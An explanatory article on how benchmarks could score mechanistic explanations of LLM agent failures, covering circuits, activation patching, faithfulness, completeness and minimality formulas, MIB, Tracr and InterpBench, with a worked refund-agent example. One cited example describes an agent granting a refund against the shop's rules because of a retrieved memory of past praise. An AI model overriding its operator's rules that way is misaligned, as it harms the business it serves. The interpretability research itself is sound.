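# Benchmarks for mechanistic explanations of AI agent failures: ground truth, faithfulness, completeness and actionability

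## Agents, trajectories and mechanistic explanations

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Its best-known results concern single predictions, identifying which parts of a language model make it finish a given sentence with a given word. Language models now also run as agents that search the web, write code or deal with customers over many steps. When an agent fails, the cause may lie several steps before the visible error. A benchmark for mechanistic explanations of such failures would be a shared collection of failed runs with known causes. Researchers could use it to check whether an explanation is correct, whether it is complete, and whether it helps to fix the agent.

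### The agent's loop

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus the code around it. They call this code the harness, though it is also commonly called the scaffold. The scaffold writes the prompt, parses the model's answer, runs any tool calls in it, tracks the state and calls the model again, until the task is over.

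A customer writes to an online shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived broken. In the notation of *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026), this message is the observation $o_t$ at time step $t$. The scaffold converts it into tokens, $x_t = enc(o_t)$, which are the word fragments that a language model reads. A history $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ carries information from step to step, chiefly as text in the model's prompt. The model uses the history and the encoded observation to produce an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t, x_t)$, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The action changes the environment, here the shop's database and payment system, from the state $E_t$ to $E_{t+1} = f_{env}(E_t, a_t)$, and the new state yields the next observation, $o_{t+1}$.

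Suppose the agent first looks up the customer's orders. The database returns two kettles, one bought in March and one in May. The broken kettle is the one from May, but the agent refunds the March kettle. The refund goes through, and the agent writes a polite confirmation.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations, reasoning text and actions in one run. Trajectories can differ between runs, even though the equations look deterministic, because a language model normally samples its tokens from a probability distribution, and customers and websites vary too. The same agent can therefore refund the right kettle in one run and the wrong one in another. The trajectory distribution gives the probability of each trajectory for a given model, scaffold, environment and set of tasks. A new prompt template can shift this distribution even if the model is unchanged.

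### What researchers look for inside the model

A behavioural study of the refund agent would collect inputs and outputs and treat the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability, in the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), examines the internal computations of a model in relation to its behaviour. These computations involve the model's parameters, which training fixes, and its activations, the numbers that arise as it processes a particular text. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, consists of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which mostly move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Heads and blocks all read from a running sum, the residual stream, and add their results to it. After $L$ layers the stream therefore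 equals the encoded input plus every layer's contribution:

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta r_\ell$$

This additive form lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. The standard example is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". As van Duijn and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in 2022 to a network of 26 attention heads, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other name to the output.

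A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a concept. Researchers look for directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues call a direction a feature only if activity along it predicts the concept and changing that activity alters the associated behaviour. They add that a direction that meets both criteria may still be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

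*Ablation* means switching off a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative one, to see what changes. If the behaviour persists, the component was not necessary for it, at least while everything else was working.

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of the model into another. The textbook case pairs a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model places in Paris, with a counterfactual prompt about the Colosseum, which it places in Rome. The researcher copies one component's activation from the clean run into the other run and measures how far "Paris" recovers:

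$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{patched}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{corrupted})}{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{clean}) - P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{corrupted})}$$

For example, if the probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch, the effect is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A value near 1 means this component alone is enough to carry the information.

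A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activations, such as whether the next action will be valid. Probes have a weakness that van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap, which is that a fact may be predictable from a layer's activations even if the model doesn't use it there.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of candidate features, then reconstructs the vector from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity in the list, and the second penalty keeps all but a few features inactive at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise.

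*Steering* changes a model's behaviour directly. In most methods, as *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu et al., 2026) describes them, the researcher adds a vector, scaled by a single coefficient, to the activations while the model runs. A common choice is the average difference between activations on examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.

### Failures on the surface and failures of the trajectory

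Which of these tools can help depends on the kind of failure. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues distinguish two kinds in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper that preceded their study. A failure is surface-level when the error is visible in the output, such as a malformed argument, a misremembered fact or a command with invalid syntax. In their example, an agent picks the right link for a question about attractions in Hong Kong but leaves out a closing bracket when it writes the link's identifier. A failure is trajectory-level when the output is well formed but the decision is wrong. In their example, an agent asked to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com runs a web search and clicks on his name. Every command works, but the agent lands on Wikipedia.

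A single bad decision can cause a failure of this second sort, as when an agent misjudges what a tool call will do. Errors can also build up, so that the agent drifts from its goal or sticks to a plan despite evidence against it.

The position paper acknowledges that the distinction is not a strict binary. Suppose the refund agent sends the payment system the wrong order number. It may have miscopied a digit, or it may have settled on the March kettle one step earlier, and the command can be identical in both cases. Sorting failures by the final output alone would put the two in one class, but a repair for miscopied digits would not fix the choice of the wrong kettle. The paper's main case, a web agent that names page elements that do not exist, is also hard to classify. A program can detect the error in a single output, yet the paper counts it as trajectory-level because it traces the error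 to a strategy that does not fit the website.

Developers can test agents, observe which tasks go wrong and train the failures away without examining the model's internals. Aghzal and colleagues argue that this approach has limits, because behavioural tests show when an agent fails but not why, tests may miss rare failures, and training against symptoms can damage a model in ways the same tests do not detect. If researchers knew the mechanism by which a model commits to a plan, they could monitor it and intervene before the failure occurs. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if mechanistic explanations predict or prevent failures that testing would have missed, and researchers have to measure whether they do.

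### The benchmark that does not exist

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their results. An ordinary agent benchmark scores what the agent did, such as whether it gave the customer the right refund. An interpretability benchmark scores an explanation, so it needs a known answer to why the model behaved as it did. Such benchmarks exist for single predictions and for sparse autoencoders, including MIB and SAEBench, both from 2025. Aghzal and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that there are none for agents. They also listed what a benchmark for agents would have to specify beyond a task and a model. The examples in the table apply their list to the refund agent.

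| Part | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Environment | A working copy of the shop's database and payment system |
| Trajectory distribution | The customers, requests, prompts and sampling settings behind the runs, and how often each kind of run occurs |
| Ground truth for the failure | Independent evidence that the agent chose the wrong order and did not merely miscopy a number |
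| Ground truth for the trigger | The input or earlier decision that led to the choice, such as a list with the older order on top |
| Definition of a correct explanation | A rule on whether an answer must name attention heads, features, a step in the run, or some combination |
| Test of faithfulness | Do the components in the explanation reproduce the wrong choice? |
| Test of completeness | Does any component outside the explanation also contribute? |
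| Test of actionability | Can someone use the explanation to stop wrong refunds without blocking right ones? |

"Faithfulness" is also used in the literature for whether a model's written reasoning is what actually led to its answer. In the table, it refers to the components in an explanation, regardless of what the agent writes about itself.

Actionability needs a separate test because it does not follow from faithfulness and completeness. Barez and colleagues point out that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, and that an intervention that works on one model may not work on another. Control does not prove understanding either. In their web-agent study, Aghzal and colleagues corrected most failures by steering but could not say what caused them. Ground truth for the trigger is probably the hardest to supply. Aghzal and colleagues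 report that nothing in their study indicated which input the agent had relied on for a given decision.

The preprints of June to November 2026 seem to contain no benchmark with all these parts. *RealControlBench*, from October, comes closest. One of its tracks has 600 conversations in which a model must call a tool, ask for missing information or hold back because no suitable tool is available. A simulated system executes each call and keeps its state from turn to turn. The track therefore provides an environment, a sample of tasks and a test of control. Steering helped little on the model Qwen3-8B, where the best method reached 10.5 per cent accuracy, against 9.5 per cent for a plain instruction in the prompt and 8.3 per cent with no help. The design of the task determines the correct decision at each critical turn, but Cai and colleagues do not establish why a model decides otherwise.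 Their benchmark can therefore be used to rank steering methods, but not to check whether an explanation is correct.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), also from October, has the opposite gap, because it examines the internals of the model judging a failed run but not those of the agent that failed. The judge has to find the earliest step that caused the failure, and language models do this poorly from the transcript. Probes recovered much more about the failing step from the judge's activations than the judge gave in its answers.

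### Three assumptions that agents strain

The missing benchmark is hard to build by applying existing tests for single predictions to agent transcripts, because the methods under test rely on conditions that a short, fixed prompt meets but an agent often does not. The position paper names three of these conditions.

*Localizability* is the assumption that a few components and a few positions in the text, all within one time step, account for the behaviour. It holds well for grammatical agreement. The choice between "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet is" depends on one noun, so a researcher knows in advance where to look. The refund agent's prompt may contain a policy document, a list of orders, a complaint and the agent's own notes, and no one knows in advance which of these mattered. The same order number may also appear in three places. If a researcher blanks out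 one copy, the model can still use another, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the number played no part. The computation may also be spread across many components that each contribute a little, so a method that tests them one at a time can miss them all. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain a single token, whereas a wrong refund involves many tokens.

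*Stationarity* is the assumption of a stable baseline for comparison. Patching needs two runs that differ in one controlled respect, but an agent's context grows with every action and its environment changes, so step seven of one run has no obvious counterpart in another. A bad decision at step $t-k$ can also produce $k$ steps that execute properly before anything visibly goes wrong, in which case an analysis of the last step examines the wrong moment. The directions that probes rely on can also change dramatically during a conversation, according to evidence cited by Aghzal and colleagues. They expect sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text to miss concepts that arise only in interaction, such as keeping track of a goal.

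This objection is weaker for a single step than for a whole run. Once the scaffold has assembled the prompt for step seven, that prompt is fixed text, so a researcher can store it, edit one line and patch activations between the two versions. The result explains one action. To explain the trajectory, the researcher must also let the edited run continue and observe what happens. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated shop but rarely on a live website.

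The *closed-system* assumption is that whatever explains the outcome lies inside the model. The November study no longer lists it by name, but the position paper gives the example of a web agent that may perform identical internal computations before and after a website's update and succeed in only one case. A refund can also fail because the payment service is down for maintenance, which nobody could discover by studying attention heads. The environment can influence the model only through what the scaffold puts into the prompt, so the model can still be treated as a closed system when the question is why the agent chose an action given its prompt, but not when the question is why the run failed. A benchmark that scores explanations of failed runs therefore has to record the state of the environment at each step and separate failures the model caused from those in which the same action would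 have succeeded at another time.

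## Definitions of a faithful, complete and minimal explanation

The formulas for faithfulness and completeness come from research on GPT-2 small, a language model far smaller than those that run today's agents, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. They proposed three criteria to check that their circuit of 26 heads accounted for the behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

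### Running part of a model

To apply these criteria, a researcher must score the whole model and the circuit with the same metric. Wang and colleagues used the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference is the logit for the right name, "Mary", minus the logit for "John", so it is positive when the model prefers "Mary". The researchers averaged it over sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The whole model scored 3.56 and preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of cases.

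To score the circuit, they switched off every attention head outside it but left all the feed-forward blocks running, so the score includes whatever those blocks contribute. That contribution is large, since the model could not do the task at all with every feed-forward block after the first switched off.

To switch off a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They didn't set the output to zero because later components may rely on its usual average value, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. The average still carries the information that a given position holds a name, but not which name it is or whether it has occurred before. They averaged only over sentences from the same template, since the same position can hold a subject in one template and a verb in another.

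### The three criteria as formulas

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. Faithfulness compares the two directly:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because models contain backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name, had begun to do so. A circuit without these backup heads can still be faithful, because the backups are not needed in a test of faithfulness.

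A test of completeness therefore removes the same set of components, $K$, from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left. The circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. If the model has a backup that the circuit lacks, some choice of $K$ will break the circuit and leave the model working.

Testing every $K$ is impractical, because even counting only whole heads, a circuit of 26 has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and found only small gaps. They also ran a greedy search, which builds $K$ by repeatedly adding the component that widens the gap most, and found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore not complete by the paper's own definition. The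 sets with large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a cruder circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, although testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. A leaderboard based on faithfulness alone would have ranked the worse explanation first. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Whether a circuit counts as complete therefore depends on how hard someone has looked for a damaging $K$, so a benchmark has to fix the search procedure in advance.

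Faithfulness and completeness share a loophole. If the "circuit" is the whole model, both gaps are exactly zero, and the explanation is useless. Minimality closes it. For every component $v$ in the circuit there must be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing $v$ has to make a difference once $K$ is gone. Without $K$ in the formula, every backup would fail, because removing a backup changes nothing while the main component still works. Each component of the GPT-2 circuit passed for some $K$, although the bar was low. The weakest changed the result by about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

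### A normalised score and two areas

A gap of 0.46 logits cannot be compared with a gap in another model or on another task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the benchmark for single predictions, use a ratio instead:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, the model with every component switched off. The score $f$ is 0 when a circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 when it matches the full model. MIB's $m$ is also a logit difference, but Mueller and colleagues switch components off by activation patching from a counterfactual prompt, so each component takes only values that a real prompt produces.

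The faithfulness ratio can exceed 1. For example, GPT-2 has attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. Researchers disagree on whether this is a good result, because some want to find the components that help with a task, while others want every component that has an effect, including harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each aim.

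Both scores avoid judging a circuit at a single size, since a method can look better or worse depending on how many components it may keep. Let $k$ be the share of the model's connections that a circuit keeps, and $C_k$ the circuit that a method proposes at that size. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

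$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and join the points with straight lines. A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. If $f = 1.2$ at some size, the extra 0.2 improves the method's CPR but worsens its CMD. CMD is more suitable for an agent's failures, because an account of a wrong refund should also include the components that made the refund less likely. Mueller and colleagues also recommend CMD for explaining everything that produces a behaviour, including an unwanted one.

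The two areas have limits as measures of an explanation. As the integral is written, four fifths of its range covers circuits that keep more than a fifth of the model, which are too large for a person to read. Neither area involves removing the same $K$ from both the circuit and the model, so a method can score well on both areas and still miss a backup. MIB avoids this problem for one small model with a built-in circuit, because the researchers know which connections belong to it.

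### An invented example with two paths

The numbers in this example are made up. The shop now allows refunds for 30 days, but the refund agent's prompt contains an old memo with a 14-day limit. A customer asks for a refund on day 20, and the agent refuses. The prompt also contains the agent's action history, which includes two earlier refusals of similar requests. Inside the model, one group of components, path A, reads the limit from the memo. Another group, path B, gets it from the earlier refusals. The measure $m$ is the probability that the agent refuses.

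The full model refuses with probability 0.90, and the empty circuit with probability 0.10. With path A alone, the probability is 0.86, so

$$f(\{A\}) = \frac{0.86 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.95$$

By this score, path A explains the refusal almost perfectly. The table shows the effect of removing the same components from each circuit and from the model.

| Removed ($K$) | Full model | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
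|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.87 | – | 0.86 |
| A and B | 0.12 | – | 0.10 |

Removing A leaves the circuit {A} empty, and its refusal rate falls to 0.10, but the full model without A still refuses at a rate of 0.82. This gap of 0.72 shows that {A} is faithful but incomplete. A developer who relies on this explanation and disables path A will reduce wrong refusals only from 90 to 82 per cent.

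The circuit {A, B} stays within 0.02 of the model in every row, so it is complete as well as faithful. It is also minimal, because once A is gone, removing B lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.10, and once B is gone, removing A lowers it from 0.86 to 0.10. If the researcher had removed components only one at a time, B would have looked almost irrelevant, because removing it from the intact circuit lowers the probability only from 0.89 to 0.86.

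Real agents show a similar redundancy. Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of available actions in a web agent's prompt at steps where the agent had made a valid choice. The choice changed only when the list was the agent's sole source for it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its action history. The experiment shows that the prompt can contain two sources for a choice. It doesn't show that the model has a separate path for each, since the same attention heads might read whichever copy is intact. A benchmark would have to test for separate paths by experiment, because it can't stipulate them as the invented example does.

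### Agreement under intervention

A circuit that passes all three criteria identifies which parts matter, but not what they compute. Knowing that A and B both matter does not reveal that they carry a number of days, or that the model compares this number with the age of the purchase. Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests claims about what parts compute. The explanation is a small causal model with named variables, each mapped to some part of the network. It is correct if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Mueller and colleagues use this standard in one of MIB's two tracks.

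For the refund agent, the causal model could have two variables, the age of the purchase $D$ and the limit $L$, and one rule, which is to refuse if $D > L$. The test takes the following steps:

1. Run the agent on the original prompt, where $D = 20$ and $L = 14$. Both the rule and the agent refuse.
2. Run it on a second prompt, in which the memo gives a limit of 30, and store the activations that the explanation assigns to $L$.
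3. In the causal model, set $L$ to 30 and keep $D$ at 20. The rule now grants the refund.
4. In the network, run the original prompt again, but insert the stored activations. The explanation passes if the agent grants the refund too.

Over many pairs of prompts $(x, x')$, the score is the share of pairs on which the rule and the network agree:

$$\Pr_{(x,\,x')}\big[\,\text{rule}(x;\ L \leftarrow L(x')) = \text{model}(x;\ h_L \leftarrow h_L(x'))\,\big]$$

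where $h_L$ stands for the activations assigned to $L$.

An explanation that assigns $L$ to path A alone is likely to fail here. The inserted activations carry the limit of 30, but path B still carries the earlier refusals, so the agent may well refuse again. The test can also be too easy. If every prompt has an empty action history, path B has no refusals to carry, and the incomplete explanation passes. If every customer complains on day 5, the refund is due under either limit, so the rule and the agent agree wherever the explanation locates $L$. The pairs that distinguish between explanations are those in which changing $L$ reverses the decision.

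A weaker version of this test needs no access to activations. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic evaluates an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do on related inputs, on the grounds that the true causes are usually unknown. One example attributes a coding error by Gemma to misleading parameter names. If that is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. However, this test cannot distinguish between two explanations that propose different mechanisms but predict the same behaviour on every input tested.

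Wang and colleagues used their circuit to make a prediction of this sort. GPT-2 finds the right name partly by detecting that the other one occurs twice, so they predicted that adding a sentence that repeats the right name would mislead it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. In a control where the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit.

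### From one action to a whole run

All these scores concern a single output, but an agent produces many. A researcher can extend them by giving the circuit the prompts that the full model received in a recorded run and counting how many of its actions match the full model's, or by letting the circuit control the agent from the beginning and checking whether the run ends in the same failure.

The results can differ greatly. If a circuit chooses the model's action with probability 0.95 at each step, and the steps are independent, it reproduces all the actions of a 20-step run with probability

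$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

To reach 0.95 for the whole run, the circuit would have to match at 99.7 per cent of steps. This calculation is only a guide, because steps in a real run are not independent. Mismatches may cluster in a few difficult runs, which would leave more of the others fully matched. After one wrong action, however, the circuit receives a prompt that the full model never received, and it may match less often from then on. Requiring identical actions is also stricter than requiring an identical outcome, because the agent can refund the same kettle whether it looks up the order by its number or by the customer's name.

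When an agent samples its actions at random, even a perfect copy of it will sometimes choose differently. If the agent chooses one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, its choices in two runs match only 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). A test that required full agreement would therefore make a perfect circuit look unfaithful. Researchers can avoid this by comparing how often the circuit and the model fail over many runs, and by reporting how often the model's own choices match between runs.

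The normalised score can still be unreliable if "failure" means any unsuccessful run. An agent with every component switched off produces gibberish and fails every task, so $m(\varnothing)$ is close to 1. If the intact agent also usually fails, $m(M)$ is close to 1 too, and the denominator is close to zero. A benchmark therefore has to measure the particular failure, such as a refund for the March kettle. The switched-off agent never issues that refund, so $m(\varnothing)$ is near zero.

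### Which inputs count

Every $F$ and $m$ above is an average, so a circuit can match the model's average while differing from the model on individual prompts. Suppose the model refuses every prompt with probability 0.90, while the circuit refuses half of them with probability 1.00 and the rest with probability 0.80. Both average 0.90, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is zero, although the circuit is wrong on every prompt. Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt instead gives 0.10.

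Rare failures can also have little effect on an average score. If an agent makes 20 wrong refunds in 1,000 steps, a circuit that reproduces every step except those 20 scores 98 per cent. A benchmark should therefore report one agreement score for failed steps and another for successful steps in similar situations.

A circuit's score on one set of inputs does not necessarily carry over to another. On the sentences with the extra name, some heads of the GPT-2 circuit attended to the repeated correct name, a pattern that did not occur in the original templates and that Wang and colleagues' analysis does not cover. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the same task, a circuit that an automated method derived from two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences. This is weak evidence,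 since a circuit with a score of 0.07 explains almost nothing even on its own inputs. Scores did not always fall when the inputs changed. A circuit derived from a variant labelled "letter" scored 0.40 on that variant and 0.42 on the two-person sentences.

The choice of replacement values also determines what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues give the example of the sentence about Mary and John. If the counterfactual prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it completes the sentence correctly. For the refund agent, swapping the 14-day memo for a 30-day memo isolates the components that carry the limit. Swapping it for a notice about delivery times would also pick out the components that detect a refund policy.

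Wang and colleagues could average over sentences with identical grammar, but an agent's prompts change and are not that uniform. A benchmark designer can make them somewhat more uniform by writing the memos, order lists and complaints to a fixed format. The resulting circuits would then be faithful with respect to that format, but a deployed agent may receive its information in a different one.

### Steps, inputs and components as causes

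If someone asks why an agent refused a refund, the answer could reasonably be a step in the run, a passage in the prompt, or a set of components in the model. Each kind of answer has its own research literature and standard of correctness.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* gives a simple formal standard for identifying the step that caused a failure. A failed run is a transcript $H = (h_1, \ldots, h_n)$, one of its steps $e$ is the mistake that caused the failure, and a method proposes a step $\hat{e}$. Step accuracy is the probability that $\hat{e} = e$. When several agents share the work, the study also reports agent accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it identifies the right agent, even if the step is wrong. Agent accuracy is coarser, and it is useless for a single-agent system because there is only one agent to choose.

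The definition assumes that one step is to blame. Aghzal and colleagues note in their position paper that an agent's commitment to a plan may emerge gradually, with no single moment at which the decision is clearly present. The refund agent could pose a simpler version of this problem. If someone corrects its refusal at step 4, it may refuse again at step 6 because of the same memo. Completeness then applies to steps as well as components, and $K$ can be a set of steps that someone corrects together.

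Input attribution is a separate task from finding circuits. Bau Lab's course page *Week 7* says it answers the question "Which inputs matter?" *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) applies input attribution to agents and treats a trajectory as a sequence of retrieved memories, tool results and thoughts. It calls these pieces "components", a word that in circuit research refers to parts of the model. The paper argues that research on failure attribution covers only runs with explicit errors and stops at locating them. In its example, an agent grants a refund against the shop's rules because it has retrieved a memory of positive feedback for an earlier refund. Identifying the step where it granted the refund would not reveal the memory.

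*Explainability in Traditional and Agentic AI Systems* (2026) arranges explanations on a similar scale, from the influence of single input features to accounts of a whole trajectory. It relies on execution logs and excludes the model's internals. In the preprint *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution* (2026), Aghzal and colleagues argue that explaining an agent requires several levels of attribution, which combine behavioural analysis with mechanistic interpretability. Their later study of web agents covers only the mechanistic level.

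For the invented refund case, a chain from the failed run down to the model's components could look like this:

| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The refusal at step 4 caused the run to fail | Return to step 4, grant the refund and let the run continue |
| Input | The old memo and the earlier refusals led to the refusal | Correct both in the prompt and see whether the agent still refuses |
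| Component | Paths A and B carry the limit from these inputs to the decision | Copy the activations of both paths from the corrected prompt into the original run |

The connections between the levels also need testing. An explanation could name the right step but a set of heads that matter only at another step, and each claim would pass when tested separately. The component test in the table can detect this mismatch because it uses the activations that the corrected prompt produced at step 4. If copying them changes the decision just as correcting the prompt did, the two paths transmit the effect of those inputs at that step.

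The chain may also run through the agent's own writing. Suppose the agent reads the memo at step 2, writes "refund limit: 14 days" in its notes at step 3, and refuses at step 4 after reading the notes. Attributing the refusal directly to parts of the prompt will identify the notes, because they are what the model uses at step 4. To trace the refusal back to the memo, a researcher has to repeat the analysis with the note as the output to explain. A benchmark would have to specify whether "the agent's notes" is a correct, partly correct or wrong answer.

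## Models built with a known mechanism or a planted behaviour

Researchers can be most certain of the right explanation when they build the mechanism or behaviour into the model themselves. Some build a small network around a known circuit, so they know exactly which components produce its output. Others train a language model to behave in a chosen way under a chosen condition, so they know what it does and when, but not which components are responsible.

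### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position in the text, as a feed-forward block does. A select-aggregate operation chooses which positions to read and averages their values, as an attention head does.

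One example program computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". At the last letter of "xacx" the answer is one half. The program marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it is not, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
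3. Replace each node with a ready-made block, here a feed-forward block for the marks and an attention head for the average.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Reserve separate directions in the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the average. Because the architecture alternates attention and feed-forward blocks, the model contains one block of each kind that does nothing. A method that includes either idle block in its circuit is wrong, which anyone can check against the program.

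Compiled models have a much simpler structure than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero and that no two features share a dimension, whereas many researchers believe that trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A method that does well on compiled models may depend on this simpler structure. Lindner and colleagues experimented with compressing the residual stream, but this leaves the unused components at zero.

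### Training a network to follow a circuit

To get more realistic models, Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to implement the compiled programs. InterpBench contains 85 of these networks, plus one that implements a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. For each program, the researchers matched every head and feed-forward block of the compiled model to a counterpart in the new network. Each new network has up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads have no assigned role.

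Training minimised a sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{interchange}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}$$

The behaviour penalty applies to wrong answers on ordinary inputs. For the interchange penalty, the researchers copied the activation of an assigned component from a run on one input into a run on another. They did the same in the compiled model and penalised any difference between the two models' outputs. This turns the test for causal abstraction into a training target. For the strictness penalty, they copied the activation of a component with no assigned role from one run into another and penalised any change in the output. They set $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

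An older version of this training had no strictness penalty, so components outside the circuit could still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$. Component A could compute the whole answer, while component B adds $x$ and component C subtracts it again. The network's output is always correct, and swapping A's activation always has the predicted effect. But swapping B's activation also changes the output, even though B is not in the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit often affected the output in networks trained without the penalty, but had little effect in networks trained with it.

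The researchers trained each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation until it passed both swapping tests on every example in the validation data. In an independent check, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ten of the circuits, run without the rest of the network's computation, agreed with the full network on 97.33 to 100 per cent of held-out answers. However, the circuits are known only for the inputs and interventions used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping their activations, some components outside the circuit changed the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

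### Scoring a proposed circuit edge by edge

A circuit discovery method usually gives every connection, or edge, an importance score and keeps the edges above some threshold. If $C^*$ is the true set of edges and $\hat{C}$ the set the method keeps, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{C} \cap C^*|}{|\hat{C}|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{C} \cap C^*|}{|C^*|}$$

Incorrect edges in the proposed circuit lower precision, and missing edges lower recall. A researcher who can compute recall can show that a circuit is incomplete without searching for a damaging set $K$.

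Suppose a method ranks the ten edges of an invented network, and the three edges that belong to the circuit come first, third and fourth. Keeping the top three edges gives precision and recall of 2/3, while keeping the top four gives precision of 3/4 and recall of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how many edges are kept. It is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and two are in the wrong order because the false edge in second place ranks above two circuit edges, so AUROC is 19/21, or about 0.90.

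AUROC can overstate how well a method finds the true circuit when that circuit is small. In a network with 1,000 edges, ten of them in the circuit, a method could rank 20 false edges above all the true ones and still score 0.98, even though its ten highest-ranked edges would all be wrong. Agents' models have very many edges, so a benchmark for agents should also report precision at a circuit size small enough for a person to read.

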